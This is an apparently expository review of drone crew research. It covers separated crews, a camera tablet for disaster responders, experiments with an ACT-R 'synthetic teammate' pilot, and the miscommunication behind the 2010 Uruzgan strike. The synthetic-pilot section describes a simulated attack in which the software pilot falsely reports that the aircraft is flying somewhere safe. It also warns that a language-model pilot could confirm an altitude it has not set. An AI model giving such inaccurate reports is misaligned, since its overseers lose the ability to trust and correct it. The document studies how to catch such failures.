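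Hu and colleagues note that drone operators and the teams who process their imagery have traditionally trained separately, even though they have to work closely together during a mission. The Canadian simulator was meant to let them practice together. Selection tests could also help. Hu and colleagues summarize a review of military personnel selection that identified 115 skills and other characteristics for drone work. The review recommended a new test of complex spoken communication because existing listening tests did not cover it.

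### NASA's trials of combined and separate roles

NASA's trials of its traffic management system for small drones concern the division of roles more than the distance between people. The system lets operators share flight plans and avoid each other at low altitude. To use it, crews had to take on the new job of operating the software that connected their ground station to the system, and NASA compared different ways of assigning that job.

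In the trial that Hu and colleagues list under 2017, 11 crews of two to five people flew real drones. In some crews, one person operated both the ground station and the traffic software, and in others two people divided these tasks. The crews that combined the roles reported better situation awareness and found it easier to fit the procedures together. Workload and communication quality seemed about the same. Some data were missing because flying conditions were unpredictable, and the researchers ran no tests of statistical significance.

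The second trial, published in 2018, involved crews of two to 12 people. Some crews had their own traffic operator, who often did other work too, and others shared one with several crews. Crews with their own operator reported a higher workload, probably because that person was doing more than one job. These crews got more of their information from their instruments, while crews that shared an operator relied more on talking to the visual observers. The shared operator had to stay in constant contact with several crews and manage several flights.

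The two trials conflict less than they seem to. One person doing two jobs doesn't need to confer with a second operator, which may explain the better situation awareness in 2017, but also has more to do, which may explain the higher workload in 2018. The Army's plan for a single Shadow operator involved the same tradeoff. Neither trial compared a flight operator and a payload operator, and traffic software needs less continuous attention than a camera following a car.

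### Why the results differ

Differences in measurement could explain part of the disagreement between the student experiments and the Canadian layout study. The students mainly used a score for photographs, waypoints and alarms, while the Canadian researchers used expert ratings and the crew members' own reports. In the first student experiment, separated crews did worse on the checklist of team behavior but had the same average score as crews in the same room. Had the students used only the checklist, they would have concluded that separation was harmful. Experts watching six people around a table may similarly have rewarded lively discussion that did little for the mission. A photograph score could also miss harm from separation, because it would not show whether a crew came close to breaking the rules on using weapons.

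Crew size also matters, because three people form three pairs who may need to talk, while six people form 15. On a single voice channel, people in larger crews wait longer to speak and hear more messages meant for others. Around a table, two people can settle a question quietly while the others keep working. The students' intercom let them choose their listeners, so separated crews kept some of this advantage, but crews of only three had less need for it.

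Separating a crew may also matter more for some kinds of information than for others. A headset works well for passing on an altitude, a speed limit or the name of the next target, which made up much of what the students needed. It works less well for "the second man from the left, behind the truck," or for an analyst's doubt about whether an object is a weapon. In such cases, seeing the same picture or a colleague's expression could prevent a misunderstanding. Cooke and colleagues warned against applying their result to very different tasks.

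They also warned that small differences in how a crew works could build up over time. The students flew no more than seven 40-minute missions, less than five hours in total, and had targets to photograph in each. A surveillance crew may spend that long watching one road before anything happens. The experiments did not test whether a flight operator and a payload operator who cannot see each other would notice if the other became tired, distracted or confused during such a shift.

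## A separate camera station for disaster responders

On many small drones, the payload operator cannot steer the camera. They look at the flight operator's screen and say where the camera should point. Researchers at Texas A&M University gave the payload operator a tablet for steering the camera directly, and tested it at a staged train derailment with 26 emergency responders. Unlike the student crews, the responders knew the work the pictures were for, although they were new to drones. The two operators had separate stations but were close enough to talk, so the studies did not test a crew working at a distance from each other.

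### A crew of three

The researchers based their model of the crew on flights after Hurricanes Katrina and Wilma. *Crew roles and operational protocols for rotary-wing micro-UAVs in close urban environments* (Murphy, Pratt and Burke, 2008) analyzed 38 flights in which crews inspected damaged structures with small helicopters, and concluded that such a crew needed three people. The Pilot (the flight operator) flew the aircraft within sight, and the Mission Specialist (the payload operator) collected the imagery. A Flight Director was responsible for everyone's safety and could stop the flight at any time.

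Murphy and colleagues thought automation might not shrink this crew, because somebody still had to protect bystanders and other aircraft. They saw more promise in using automation to fit more flights into a mission and reduce the training pilots need.

Some payload operators on the hurricane flights had their own screen and a radio controller for the camera. In the doctoral dissertation *Mission Specialist Human-Robot Interaction in Micro Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Peschel (2012) found no small drone with a display designed for the payload operator's job. Payload operators usually shared the flight operator's screen or had a copy of it, including the battery voltage and distance from home. In *On the Human–Machine Interaction of Unmanned Aerial System Mission Specialists*, Peschel and Murphy (2013) surveyed 17 drones of all sizes and warned that the interfaces on smaller ones could cause unintended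 conflict between the two operators.

### Five guidelines and a tablet

Peschel drew five design guidelines from published principles on how people use computers and robots:

- Keep interaction simple, with one screen, one gesture per command and every function a single step away.
- Label what is on the screen, so that nobody mistakes a saved picture for live video.
- Use natural actions such as touch, because a keyboard is awkward outdoors.
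- Provide cues that help the crew communicate, such as an alert when the camera has taken a photo.
- Leave room for new functions and equipment.

The iPad showed live video from the drone. Swiping up or down tilted the camera, pinching zoomed it, and a button took a photo. Each command went over a wireless network to a laptop connected to the drone's base station, which relayed it to the aircraft. The video came back through the same laptop, and the iPad stored the photos.

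The tablet had no flight commands, so a payload operator who wanted the aircraft to turn had to ask the flight operator aloud. A NATO Level 3 station has the same limit, but its software enforces it by checking each station's authority, whereas Peschel left the commands out of the tablet.

### The first study: 16 responders who preferred to ask

Both studies took place at Disaster City, a training site with full-scale mock wreckage. The participants specialized in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear emergencies. Each took part in two flights, one with each way of controlling the camera, for a total of 32 flights in the first study and 20 in the second.

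On every flight, the flight operator took the drone to three preset points and held it at each one. There, a researcher asked about the wreck, for example how many vents were on top of the tanker truck or whether the tank had any punctures. The participant looked for the answer through the camera and then photographed what they found.

In the first study, 16 responders tried two arrangements. In one, they watched the video on a laptop and directed the flight operator with set phrases such as "zoom camera in." In the other, they steered the camera with the tablet and could not ask the flight operator to move it. They had no hands-on practice, and flights lasted at most seven minutes.

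Participants took an average of 6.6 photos per flight by speaking and 3.9 with the tablet. They rated their confidence and comfort at 4.5 out of 5 when speaking and 3.6 with the tablet. The number of photos is a poor measure of performance, though, because one good picture was enough and taking more had no downside. Some participants had the flight operator turn the drone in a full circle to photograph everything around it. On well-defined tasks, such as reading the number on a train car, the two arrangements produced similar results.

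There was also a delay before the tablet's commands reached the camera, partly because the drone was an older model, while the flight operator's own controls were quick and smooth. Participants were therefore comparing a slow tablet with a skilled professional using responsive controls. In *Exploratory Results for a Mission Specialist Interface*, Peschel and Duncan (2012) concluded only that a refined version could be useful for further research.

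Both arrangements left out information that participants needed. Every participant had trouble at least once telling how far the camera had tilted or zoomed, and some kept trying to zoom in when the zoom was already at its limit. In winds above 10 miles per hour, the drone rocked, so participants could not tell whether they had tilted the camera too far. Peschel added tilt and zoom indicators, a compass, and a map with the drone's position and heading.

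### The second study: ten responders with a choice

Peschel used a different drone for the second study and planned for 16 participants, but scheduling, weather and equipment problems reduced the number to ten, all men. On one flight, they watched plain video on a tablet and spoke all their camera commands. On the other, they had the improved tablet and could either steer the camera themselves or ask the flight operator to do it. Peschel allowed ten minutes for each of these flights and gave participants a practice flight before each one.

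The table gives the measured results. The times run from the researcher's question to the participant's response.

| Measure | Speaking only | Tablet and speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an object | 5.8 s | 3.3 s |
| Answering a question about it | 6.7 s | 4.8 s |
| Taking a photo | 6.7 s | 5.6 s |
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 79.3 | 80.5 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The times are geometric means, which give less weight to very slow responses than ordinary averages do. With an ordinary average, the tablet was slower for photos, at 21.9 seconds compared with 17.3. Peschel noticed that participants carefully centered the object when they took the photo themselves but not when the flight operator took it. The extra time may have produced better pictures, but the researchers did not compare their quality.

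The data are too variable to support Peschel's conclusion, based on the lack of a significant difference, that the tasks took the same amount of time. If each task counts as a separate observation, as in Peschel's analysis, the photo times are compatible with the tablet cutting the time roughly in half or increasing it by more than half.

The averages also leave out some tasks. Each arrangement could have produced 180 task times, but Peschel analyzed 157 for speaking only and 144 for the tablet. If participants ran out of time on the missing tasks, the averages make the tablet look better than it was.

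### Confidence is not performance

After both flights, participants said which arrangement they felt more confident and comfortable with, and which produced the best performance. *Design and Field Evaluation of a Mission Specialist Interface* (Peschel, Duncan and Murphy, 2022) reported the same ten-person experiment again, with slightly different numbers. The table shows how many of the ten favored having the tablet as well as speech.

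| Question | 2012 report | 2022 report |
|---|---|---|
| Most confidence finding objects | 9 | 8 |
| Most comfort finding objects | 6 | 6 |
| Most confidence taking photos | 9 | 9 |
| Most comfort taking photos | 8 | 9 |
| Most confidence or comfort tilting and zooming | 5 | 5 |
| Best performance, individually or as a team | 6 | 6 |

Participants' strongest preference was for taking photos, which required one press of a button. They were evenly divided on tilting and zooming, which make up most of the work of steering this camera. The questionnaire let them choose the tablet, the flight operator or both, but the published results combine these three answers into two groups, so they don't show how many people liked steering the camera and how many just liked having a choice.

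The 2022 paper also used a stricter prediction about speed. Peschel had originally predicted that people would work at least as fast with the tablet, whereas Peschel and colleagues predicted that they would work faster. The results did not support this. They supported the prediction that participants would feel more confident and comfortable, but the data came from the same ten people, so the paper does not independently confirm the earlier finding.

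According to the paper's abstract, a majority of the 26 experts in its experiments preferred the responders' own interface. That majority comes from the ten people in the second study. The 16 in the first study rated speaking higher, but their tablet was slower and did not let them ask the flight operator for help with the camera.

### Why the tablet did not replace talking

Given the choice, all ten participants used both touch and speech to control the camera. Peschel concluded that the crew's common ground was both visual and verbal. The two operators could look at the same tanker truck in the picture, but they still had to talk about what they wanted to see next and who would move the camera.

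Every participant, at least once, moved the camera on the tablet while asking the flight operator to make the same movement. If both tilt the camera down toward a wheel, it goes too far and somebody has to bring it back. The live video shows where the camera is pointing but not that a colleague is about to move it. Saying "I'll tilt down" would prevent the mistake, whereas "tilt down" leaves it unclear whether the speaker is also using the tablet.

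It is harder to tell which part of the improved tablet people liked, because they gained direct control at the same time as the map, compass and camera indicators. Peschel arranged the possible designs in a grid with three ways of dividing camera control and three amounts of information on the screen, but the studies covered only three of the nine combinations. None of the three paired spoken commands with the new indicators, which would be a useful test. A participant who can see that the camera is at full zoom has no reason to ask for more, so the indicators might have improved the spoken arrangement too.

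Participants also reported more trust in the flight operator than in the drone, and Peschel inferred that an untrained payload operator wants a human pilot. Peschel and colleagues warned that replacing the pilot with software might change how well the payload operator performs. They did not test this or try a flight operator at another site.

### Commanders wanted the camera, but so did others

Six of the ten participants had experience as commanders, for example as fire captains. When asked which arrangement gave the best team performance, all six chose the tablet with speech, and the four without command experience chose speech alone. Peschel called this the "Commander Effect."

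The reason is uncertain. After the first study, in which most participants had held senior posts, Peschel suspected that supervisors would rather give instructions than do technical work themselves. The second study suggested the opposite. Commanders may have wanted to keep the ability to give orders, which would explain both results. With the first tablet, they could no longer give orders about the camera, while with the second they could give an order or make a quick adjustment themselves. People without command experience may have been more used to leaving equipment to its regular operator.

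Nine of the ten participants felt most confident taking photos with the tablet available, including at least three of the four non-commanders. The claim that non-commanders preferred only to ask the pilot is therefore too broad. Command experience seems to have affected participants' opinions of the team's performance more than their wish to take photos themselves.

Peschel also described a "Responsibility Effect," in which people who expected to maintain their organization's drone tended to prefer asking the flight operator. The correlation was 0.60, slightly below the 0.63 required for significance in the usual two-sided test with a sample of ten. The 2022 paper includes the finding about commanders but omits this one.

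With so few people, a department should not assign camera control by rank. It could let each responder try both methods for a few minutes. Participants in the second study took an average of three minutes to show they could use the controls.

### What a ten-minute flight leaves out

The drones hovered at fixed points about 50 to 70 feet up while participants looked at stationary wreckage. Participants did not have to pay attention between points, and they never had to follow a moving vehicle, choose the next viewpoint or stay alert for an hour. A tablet might help more with a moving target, because there is less time to describe each camera movement, but the tablet's delay would also matter more.

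Peschel and colleagues did not measure the flight operator's workload. Spoken camera commands give the flight operator a second task, which they might have to ignore in an emergency. The tablet could reduce this workload, or increase it if the flight operator has to answer requests and correct movements that both people have made. The researchers recommended studying this, along with longer missions.

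Three of the 26 responders had such heavily callused fingers that the touch screen did not register them properly, so they used a knuckle or another finger. Chemical-protection gloves could cause similar problems. A payload station for this work may also need physical buttons or a joystick, even though touch fits the guideline on natural interaction.

Participants' expertise also interfered with the test. When the researcher asked about spilled material, some looked for the warning placards on the train cars instead, because they considered the cargo more important. Peschel treated this as straying from the task and recommended a clear plan before takeoff. In a real derailment, concern about the cargo could also be a good reason to change the plan, and the payload operator would then need to know how much flying time remained.

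### What to show and what to withhold

The strongest evidence supports adding a display of how far the camera has tilted and zoomed and whether it has reached its limit. All 16 people in the first study had trouble without this information. A map showing the drone's position and heading also makes sense, because the payload operator needs to know which side of a train car they are looking at. However, the researchers did not test the map separately.

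Peschel classed battery voltage, flight time and distance from home as information for the flight operator and removed it from the payload operator's screen. Neither study tested whether removing it helped. An untrained responder probably has no use for the battery voltage, but a message such as "four minutes left at this viewpoint" would help them decide whether to take another photo. The station should also warn the responder when the flight operator is about to move the aircraft. A trained payload operator who helps monitor the flight, as on the MQ-9, needs more of the original data.

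The camera station should not include commands to move, climb or land the aircraft, because its users lack flight training and the flight operator is responsible for people nearby. The experiments did not test this by comparing tablets with and without these commands. Whether to include a command to turn on the spot is less clear. The camera on the first drone could not turn sideways, so looking left meant turning the whole aircraft. A button could send the requested turn to the flight operator for approval, which would avoid a spoken exchange without giving the payload operator control of the aircraft.

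Only one person at a time should be able to move the camera, and both screens should show who that is. The flight operator should be able to take control in an emergency but otherwise have to wait for the payload operator to release it. This would prevent the double movements at Disaster City, but it would add a step each time the two switched. Every participant in the second study switched between steering and asking, so releasing the camera would have to take no more than one tap.

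## Crews whose pilot is a computer program

Researchers in Arizona tested how a crew works when a program, called the "synthetic teammate", replaces the flight operator. They used the simulated photo mission from the student experiments on separated crews. The navigator and payload operator were still human. They could not set the drone's speed or altitude themselves, so they had to send the program text messages, as they would to a human colleague.

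*Cognitive Coordination on the Network Centric Battlefield* (Cooke and Myers, 2009) says the program could serve as a training partner for human crews and, in experiments, as a crew member whose behavior the researchers controlled. The Air Force's research office funded only two of the three planned years. The program was not yet ready to join a crew when the funding ended, but development continued.

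### How the synthetic pilot worked

The Air Force Research Laboratory built the synthetic pilot with ACT-R, a framework for simulating human memory, vision and hand movements. An ACT-R program consists largely of if-then rules. One rule might be that if the next waypoint's altitude limit is missing from memory, the program asks the navigator for it. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) reports that the synthetic pilot had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words.

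The program had four main parts. One interpreted incoming messages, one composed replies and questions, and one flew the aircraft. The fourth kept a record of the current situation, which the others used and updated. If the navigator wrote that a target had a ceiling of 3,100 feet, the first part would extract the limit, the situation record would store it, and the flying part would choose an altitude below it.

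The program handled text better than speech, so the researchers first tested how typing affected all-human crews. Ten crews used headsets and ten typed. Recipients took an average of 10.5 seconds to open a typed message, and crews with shorter delays tended to score higher. Crews with headsets scored higher in every mission, but the overall difference was not statistically significant.

People also had to adapt their writing to the program, because ambiguous or cryptic messages could confuse it or even make it malfunction. The researchers gave them model messages to follow. *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming* (Lematta, 2019) reproduces the instructions from a later experiment. Crew members were to write plain sentences and avoid shorthand such as "A>3000" for an altitude above 3,000 feet. The navigator was to put everything about a waypoint into one message,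 because if the payload operator sent a message between two parts, the pilot could apply a limit to the wrong waypoint.

### One photograph, three exchanges

Each photograph required three exchanges, which the researchers called information, negotiation and feedback. Lematta's sample messages for a target named H-AREA show what each crew member needed from the others.

The navigator starts by sending the pilot the restrictions for approaching and photographing the target. The drone must fly at 50 to 200 knots, there is no altitude limit, and the crew can take the photo within five miles of the target.

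The payload operator then negotiates altitude and speed with the pilot. For example, if the camera settings for H-AREA require an altitude above 3,000 feet, the payload operator asks the pilot to climb, and the pilot has to check the request against the navigator's limits. While adjusting the zoom, focus and shutter speed, the payload operator needs to know that the aircraft will stay at the agreed altitude and speed.

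Finally, the payload operator compares the photo with an example of a good one and gives the other two feedback. The pilot needs this feedback to either leave or go back for another attempt, and the navigator needs it to determine whether the crew is ready for the next waypoint.

The researchers summarized the timing of these exchanges with a coordination score, (*F* − *I*) / (*F* − *N*), where *I*, *N* and *F* are the times of the information, negotiation and feedback. For example, if the information arrives at 0 minutes, the negotiation takes place at 2 minutes and the feedback at 3 minutes, the score is 3 / 1 = 3. A score below 1 means that the payload operator and pilot negotiated before the navigator had sent the restrictions, so they may have agreed on an altitude that the drone was not allowed to use. A higher score is not necessarily better once it is above 1. The researchers were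 more interested in how the score changed from one target to the next.

### The program against novice and expert pilots

The main experiment had 30 crews, divided into three groups of ten by kind of pilot. In the first group, the synthetic pilot flew. In the second, the pilot was a volunteer as new to the task as the other two crew members. In the third, an experienced researcher flew and followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moments. Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes.

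| Average result | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score (maximum 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (maximum 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at targets (maximum 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates sent within the crew | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

Mission scores did not differ significantly between crews with the synthetic pilot and crews with a novice, and Cooke and colleagues concluded that the program performed comparably to a human under normal conditions. However, the program's crews scored 46 points lower on efficiency. A crew lost one point for every second within range of a target and 200 points for a bad or missed photo, so the gap is equivalent to 46 extra seconds at each target, or about one more failed photo in every four or five.

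The program also stopped responding to its crew in four of its 50 missions, and the researchers replaced those mission scores with statistical estimates. Assuming the estimates were close to the program's average, counting all four missions as zero would lower its crews' average to about 270. That is still above the novices' average, so the estimates probably do not explain the similar mission scores. But in real operations, a pilot that stops responding on 8% of flights would be unacceptable.

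A pilot that does well with predictable software partners can evidently do much worse with people. In 120 earlier test runs with simple software in the other two seats, the program averaged 889 points, more than the human experts later did. With people in those seats, its average fell to 608, and its scores declined over the first four missions while the novices' improved. Flying skill alone therefore does not explain the program's low score, though malfunctions may have caused some of the loss.

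To test situation awareness, the researchers introduced unexpected events, such as a new target mid-mission, and recorded whether the crew dealt with them. The odds of success were about four times as high with the expert pilot as with a novice, and about seven times as high as with the program. The difference between the program and the novices was not significant. The expert was one of the experimenters, so these results show how much a very good pilot can help rather than what an ordinary trained pilot would achieve.

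The crews also differed in how they coordinated. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019) describes an analysis of which crew members sent messages in each minute and how much these patterns repeated. In three example crews, repetition was 52 percent with the program, 34 percent with a novice and 47 percent with the expert. The researchers inferred that crews do best when their coordination is neither too rigid nor too loose. However, much of the repetition in the program's crew came from periods when nobody sent a message. Because silence and a well-practiced routine can both raise this measure, it would be a poor target for training.

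In novice crews, questions about other members' status fell from 14.2 in the first mission to 7.4 in the last. In crews with the synthetic pilot, they stayed at about 5.5. Cooke and colleagues described the synthetic-pilot crews as "pulling" information (requesting it) more than "pushing" it (sending it unprompted), although their members asked about each other's status less often than people in the human crews did. The synthetic-pilot crews stood out more for sending the fewest updates and having to repeat requests more often.

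People's expectations of software may have contributed. In a separate experiment with 20 all-human crews, the researchers told the navigator and payload operator in half of them that their pilot was a program. These crews had nearly the same mission scores as the others, reported less workload by the last mission and liked their pilot more, but they planned less and were less efficient at targets. The deception may not have been very convincing, since 90 percent of the people in those crews later said they had suspected the pilot was human, although the question they were asked suggested that answer.

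### Ten missions with planned failures

The next experiment tested what crews do when their equipment or their pilot fails. An experimenter in another room played the synthetic pilot, using a script and a limited vocabulary, so the failures would happen on schedule. The 22 crews, each made up of a navigator and a payload operator, believed the pilot was software. They flew four missions in one session and six more a week or two later.

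The first mission had no failures. Every later mission had one display failure and one pilot failure, and the crew had about 400 seconds to recover from each. The last mission also included a simulated cyberattack.

| Failure | How the crew could recover |
|---|---|
| The payload operator's screen loses the aircraft's status | A colleague sends the missing information |
| The pilot's screen loses status information, or speed and altitude | The others send it to the pilot |
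| The pilot misunderstands all or part of a waypoint message | The others keep sending the correct details |
| The pilot leaves a target before the payload operator has a photo | The others tell the pilot to go back |
| An attacker makes the pilot fly into enemy territory | The crew contacts intelligence staff |

Crew members could see when their own screens went blank, but the pilot's mistakes were harder to notice because it did not confirm how it had interpreted their requests. The navigator and payload operator had to compare the aircraft's movements and the pilot's questions with what they had asked for. During the cyberattack, the pilot's messages gave no warning because they falsely reported that the aircraft was flying somewhere safe.

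Cooke (2019) reported in *Human-Autonomy Teaming* that crews recovered from 65 percent of the display failures and 64 percent of the pilot failures, but only nine of the 22 crews (41 percent) dealt with the cyberattack. Over the missions, crews got better at handling display failures and worse at handling pilot failures. The decline may reflect a change in the mix of pilot failures rather than less alert crews. The pilot left a target too early in one of the three pilot failures in the first session and in three of the six in the second. If that mistake was harder to correct in time, the recovery rate would have fallen even if crews were just as skilled.

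### What the better crews did

The researchers sorted crews into high, middle and low groups using their scores and the number of failures they had overcome. As expected from this sorting, the high group overcame more failures. Differences in the messages people wrote are more informative, because the researchers did not use them to form the groups.

Lematta counted messages that differed from anything the crew had sent before and fell outside the routine for photographing a target. The high group averaged about 46 per mission, the low group 36 and the middle group 22. Only the difference between the high and middle groups was significant, at a loose threshold of 10 percent. Trying new ways to communicate may help, but the low group did so often without good results. Lematta suggested that the low group's messages may have had the wrong content or come at the wrong time.

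*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) drew on a comparison of the three most effective crews with the three least effective. The two main kinds of failure were display failures, which required people to share information quickly, and pilot failures, which required them to keep correcting the pilot until it did what they wanted. A payload operator who writes "go back to H-AREA" once and then waits may lose the photo if the pilot ignores the message.

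*Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2021) compares two crews on the last mission. In the stronger crew, every member wrote more often during each failure, and the crew recovered from all three failures. The weaker crew responded well to the display failure, but its navigator did not help correct the pilot's later mistake. During the cyberattack, its payload operator either failed to anticipate what the others needed or did not notice that anything was wrong.

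Trust in the pilot fell between the two sessions, and Cooke reported that it was lowest in the low-performing crews. Poor performance may have caused the distrust rather than the other way around, since a crew that keeps losing photos because of its pilot has good reason to trust it less. In Demir and colleagues' analysis, trust accounted for only 12 percent of the variation in how often crews recovered from pilot failures.

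A training experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. Johnson and colleagues gave each of 30 crews one of three kinds of training, again with an experimenter posing as a synthetic pilot. In one version, the pilot sent and requested information about targets earlier than usual during a single practice mission. Crews trained this way later sent more information for each request they made, photographed targets faster and overcame more pilot failures. The researchers had expected the training to help with display failures instead, so their explanation of the two kinds of failure may be too simple. Another version taught crews about the pilot's weaknesses and encouraged persistence. These crews' trust stayed steadier, but they performed no better than crews with ordinary training.

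### Why a pilot that only answers is hard to work with

A synthetic pilot that gives information only when asked leaves the payload operator to work out what to ask and when. Cooke presented about ten minutes of messages from a mission with the actual synthetic pilot. The payload operator reported a good photo and told the pilot to move on, then repeated the instruction 42 seconds later. The pilot sent only three messages in those ten minutes, all of them questions about waypoints. None confirmed the instruction or gave the altitude planned for the next photo.

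Asking for such details takes time when the payload operator has little to spare. At 200 knots, a drone crosses the middle of a target area with a five-mile radius in about three minutes. If the payload operator has to ask three questions and each answer sits unread for 10.5 seconds, the delays add up to about half a minute. The operator must also think of and type the questions while adjusting the camera. An update sent before the drone reaches the target area would take up none of those three minutes.

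More displays would solve only part of this problem. The payload operator's screen already showed the aircraft's status when it was working, but the operator can't tell from an altitude reading of 2,800 feet whether the pilot is climbing to the requested 3,000 feet or has misinterpreted the request. The operator needs to know what the pilot will do next, especially whether it will wait for the photo. A short confirmation such as "climbing to 3,000 feet, holding there until you report a good photo" would let the operator catch an error while there was still time to correct it.

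The pilot's way of communicating also seems to affect the rest of the crew. People may stop volunteering information to a pilot that never acknowledges it, and the navigator and payload operator may then tell each other less too. The training experiment suggests that a pilot can also improve communication, since people communicated better in later missions after one practice mission with a pilot that volunteered more information.

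### What would carry over to newer programs

The synthetic pilot predates large language models, which interpret misspellings, shorthand and varied phrasing much better than its rules did. Crews with a newer program would probably not need a sheet of approved sentences, so the exact scores from these experiments are a poor guide to how such crews would perform.

A computer pilot could easily still fail to volunteer information. A language model that runs only when it receives a message will never report a change of altitude unprompted, however well it writes. Designers would have to make certain events trigger an update, such as accepting a request, reaching an agreed altitude or preparing to leave a target. They should also generate confirmations from the autopilot's actual settings. Otherwise, the program might write "climbing to 3,000 feet" when it had set the autopilot to 2,000.

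The lesson from the cyberattack probably applies even more strongly to newer programs, because their fluent messages could make a false report more convincing. The payload operator therefore needs the aircraft's position from a source that does not depend on the pilot program. The training experiment also suggests that warning people about a program's weaknesses is not enough to make them better at correcting its mistakes.

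Software could prevent some of those mistakes by requiring permission. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, distinguished systems that act only after a person consents from systems that act unless a person vetoes in time. Requiring consent before the drone leaves a target seems safer for a crew that communicates by text, because a veto might go unread while the drone flies away. The drone would still need a time limit or a fuel reserve that overrides the wait, so that a distracted payload operator could not keep it circling indefinitely.

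A fair test of a newer pilot would compare two versions of the same program, one that only answers questions and one that also volunteers updates. The synthetic, novice and expert pilots differed in flying skill as well as communication, so comparing them cannot show how much of the expert's advantage came from volunteering updates.

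## The 2010 Uruzgan strike: video analysts far from the drone crew

On the morning of February 21, 2010, U.S. helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, because the officer who ordered the strike believed they carried Taliban fighters. The passengers were civilians. A Predator drone had followed the vehicles for about three and a half hours, while analysts in Florida watched its video and reported seeing children. The report of children reached the soldiers who called in the strike, but only after the drone's crew in Nevada had changed its wording.

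Army Major General Timothy McHale led the U.S. military's investigation, whose file runs to about 2,000 pages of interviews, maps and records. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) reproduces the official record of the crew's conversations and radio calls, which the Los Angeles Times obtained through a freedom of information request.

Accounts of the death toll differ. According to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, a condensed Los Angeles Times report, the U.S. military counted 15 or 16 dead and 12 wounded, while elders from the victims' villages counted 23 dead, including boys aged three and four. In *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), U.S. Forces Afghanistan itself put the number at "up to 23". The Army made 23 payments to families of the dead, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay that quotes the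 investigation file at length. The payments suggest that the Army came to accept the elders' figure, at least for compensation.

### Who could see the vehicles

A 12-member U.S. special forces team and about 50 Afghan police and soldiers had landed near the village of Khod before dawn to look for a bomb factory. The team's captain, the ground force commander, had the authority to order a strike. An air controller beside the captain spoke to the aircrews by radio.

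| Place | People | Saw the drone's video? | Main links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near Khod | Ground force commander and air controller | No | Radio to aircraft, satellite link to Kandahar |
| Creech, Nevada | Flight operator, payload operator and intelligence coordinator | Yes | Radio to the air controller, text chat with analysts and command posts |
| Hurlburt Field, Florida | Video analysts, or "screeners" | Yes | Text chat with Creech and Kandahar |
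| Kandahar | Special operations command post | Yes | Text chat, satellite link to the ground commander |
| Bagram | Higher special operations headquarters | Yes | Phone to Kandahar |
| In the air | Two helicopter crews | No | Radio to the air controller |

In this crew, the payload operator steered the camera but shared with the analysts the job of interpreting its pictures. HuffPost's *Kill Chain* describes the Florida team as a coordinator, two screeners and two video analysts, one of whom watched while the other typed. The officer in charge later doubled every position because there were several vehicles and dozens of people to follow. More people then watched the video, but the Nevada crew still had to relay their conclusions to the air controller.

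### How "two children" became one adolescent

At 5:36 a.m., the analysts typed that at least one child was near an SUV. A minute later, they added that the child was helping to load it. The intelligence coordinator read these messages aloud in Nevada. The payload operator doubted that children would be out at that hour and asked for a still image. The flight operator complained that the analysts should have written "possible child".

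At 5:38, the analysts reported two children at the SUV. The flight operator radioed the air controller that the analysts were calling "two possible children", and later told McHale that the crew used "possible" when it was unsure about an analyst's observation. A crew should report its doubts, but the air controller could not tell that this doubt was the crew's, not the analysts'. With a few more seconds, the flight operator could have given both opinions by saying, "The analysts report two children, but we can't see them."

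At 5:40, the analysts wrote that a man had helped a child into the back of the SUV. Meanwhile, the crew thought they saw a scuffle in the back of a pickup truck. Without consulting the analysts, the flight operator told the air controller that the crew had seen the "potential use of human shields". It is unclear whether the analysts and the crew were describing the same event.

Two hours later, the flight operator passed on a count of 21 "military-aged males", no females and two possible children. The air controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers. The payload operator guessed that the children were about 12, and the flight operator radioed that they looked like early teens. The analysts agreed on "adolescents" only after that, and they soon reduced the number of adolescents to one. If they had already seen the crew's guess, their agreement was weaker evidence than an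 independent estimate would have been.

The air controller promised to tell the ground commander, but added that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. In the messages that Geographical Imaginations quotes, the analysts never reported an armed child. According to The Week, as many as four children under six were in the vehicles, so the first reports were closer to the truth than the later ones.

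### How possible weapons became heavy weapons

Reports of weapons became more certain as reports of children became less so. At 5:34, the analysts typed that one man had a "possible weapon". Two minutes later, the Kandahar command post logged a report from the ground commander that 43 to 55 people were "carrying weapons", supposedly with positive identification from the drone's video. Shortly after 6:30, a helicopter officer radioed that the team was responding to trucks with heavy weapons. The Predator crew had found no heavy weapons, and the source of the phrase remains unclear.

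The request for helicopters changed in a similar way. The ground commander had asked for aircraft as a precaution, using a label that special forces had invented for a fight that might be coming. By the time the request reached the helicopter base, it described troops already in a fight. The crews rushed to take off, believing that soldiers they knew were about to be overrun.

The term "positive identification" made matters worse. Under the military's rules, it meant reasonable certainty that someone or something was a legitimate military target. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, shows that people on the radio also used it to mean they had recognized a rifle, so a listener could mistake a report of a rifle for a judgment that everybody in the vehicles was a legitimate target.

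### The warning that never reached the ground

Just before 7:00, after two fighter jets flew over, the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. At 7:08, the air controller said the vehicles might be trying to avoid contact or get around the soldiers' side ("flanking"). The flight operator replied that the crew could not tell yet.

The analysts had an answer two minutes later. They had followed the vehicles on a digital map and seen them pass every turnoff toward the soldiers. Their chief screener typed that the vehicles seemed to be "evading the area", and then that they were too far away to be flanking. The intelligence coordinator replied that it was too soon to tell and later suggested that the jets had frightened the drivers. Nobody in Nevada passed the analysts' assessment to the air controller. The analysts could not hear the radio, so they did not know this and were astonished when the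 helicopters fired about an hour and a half later.

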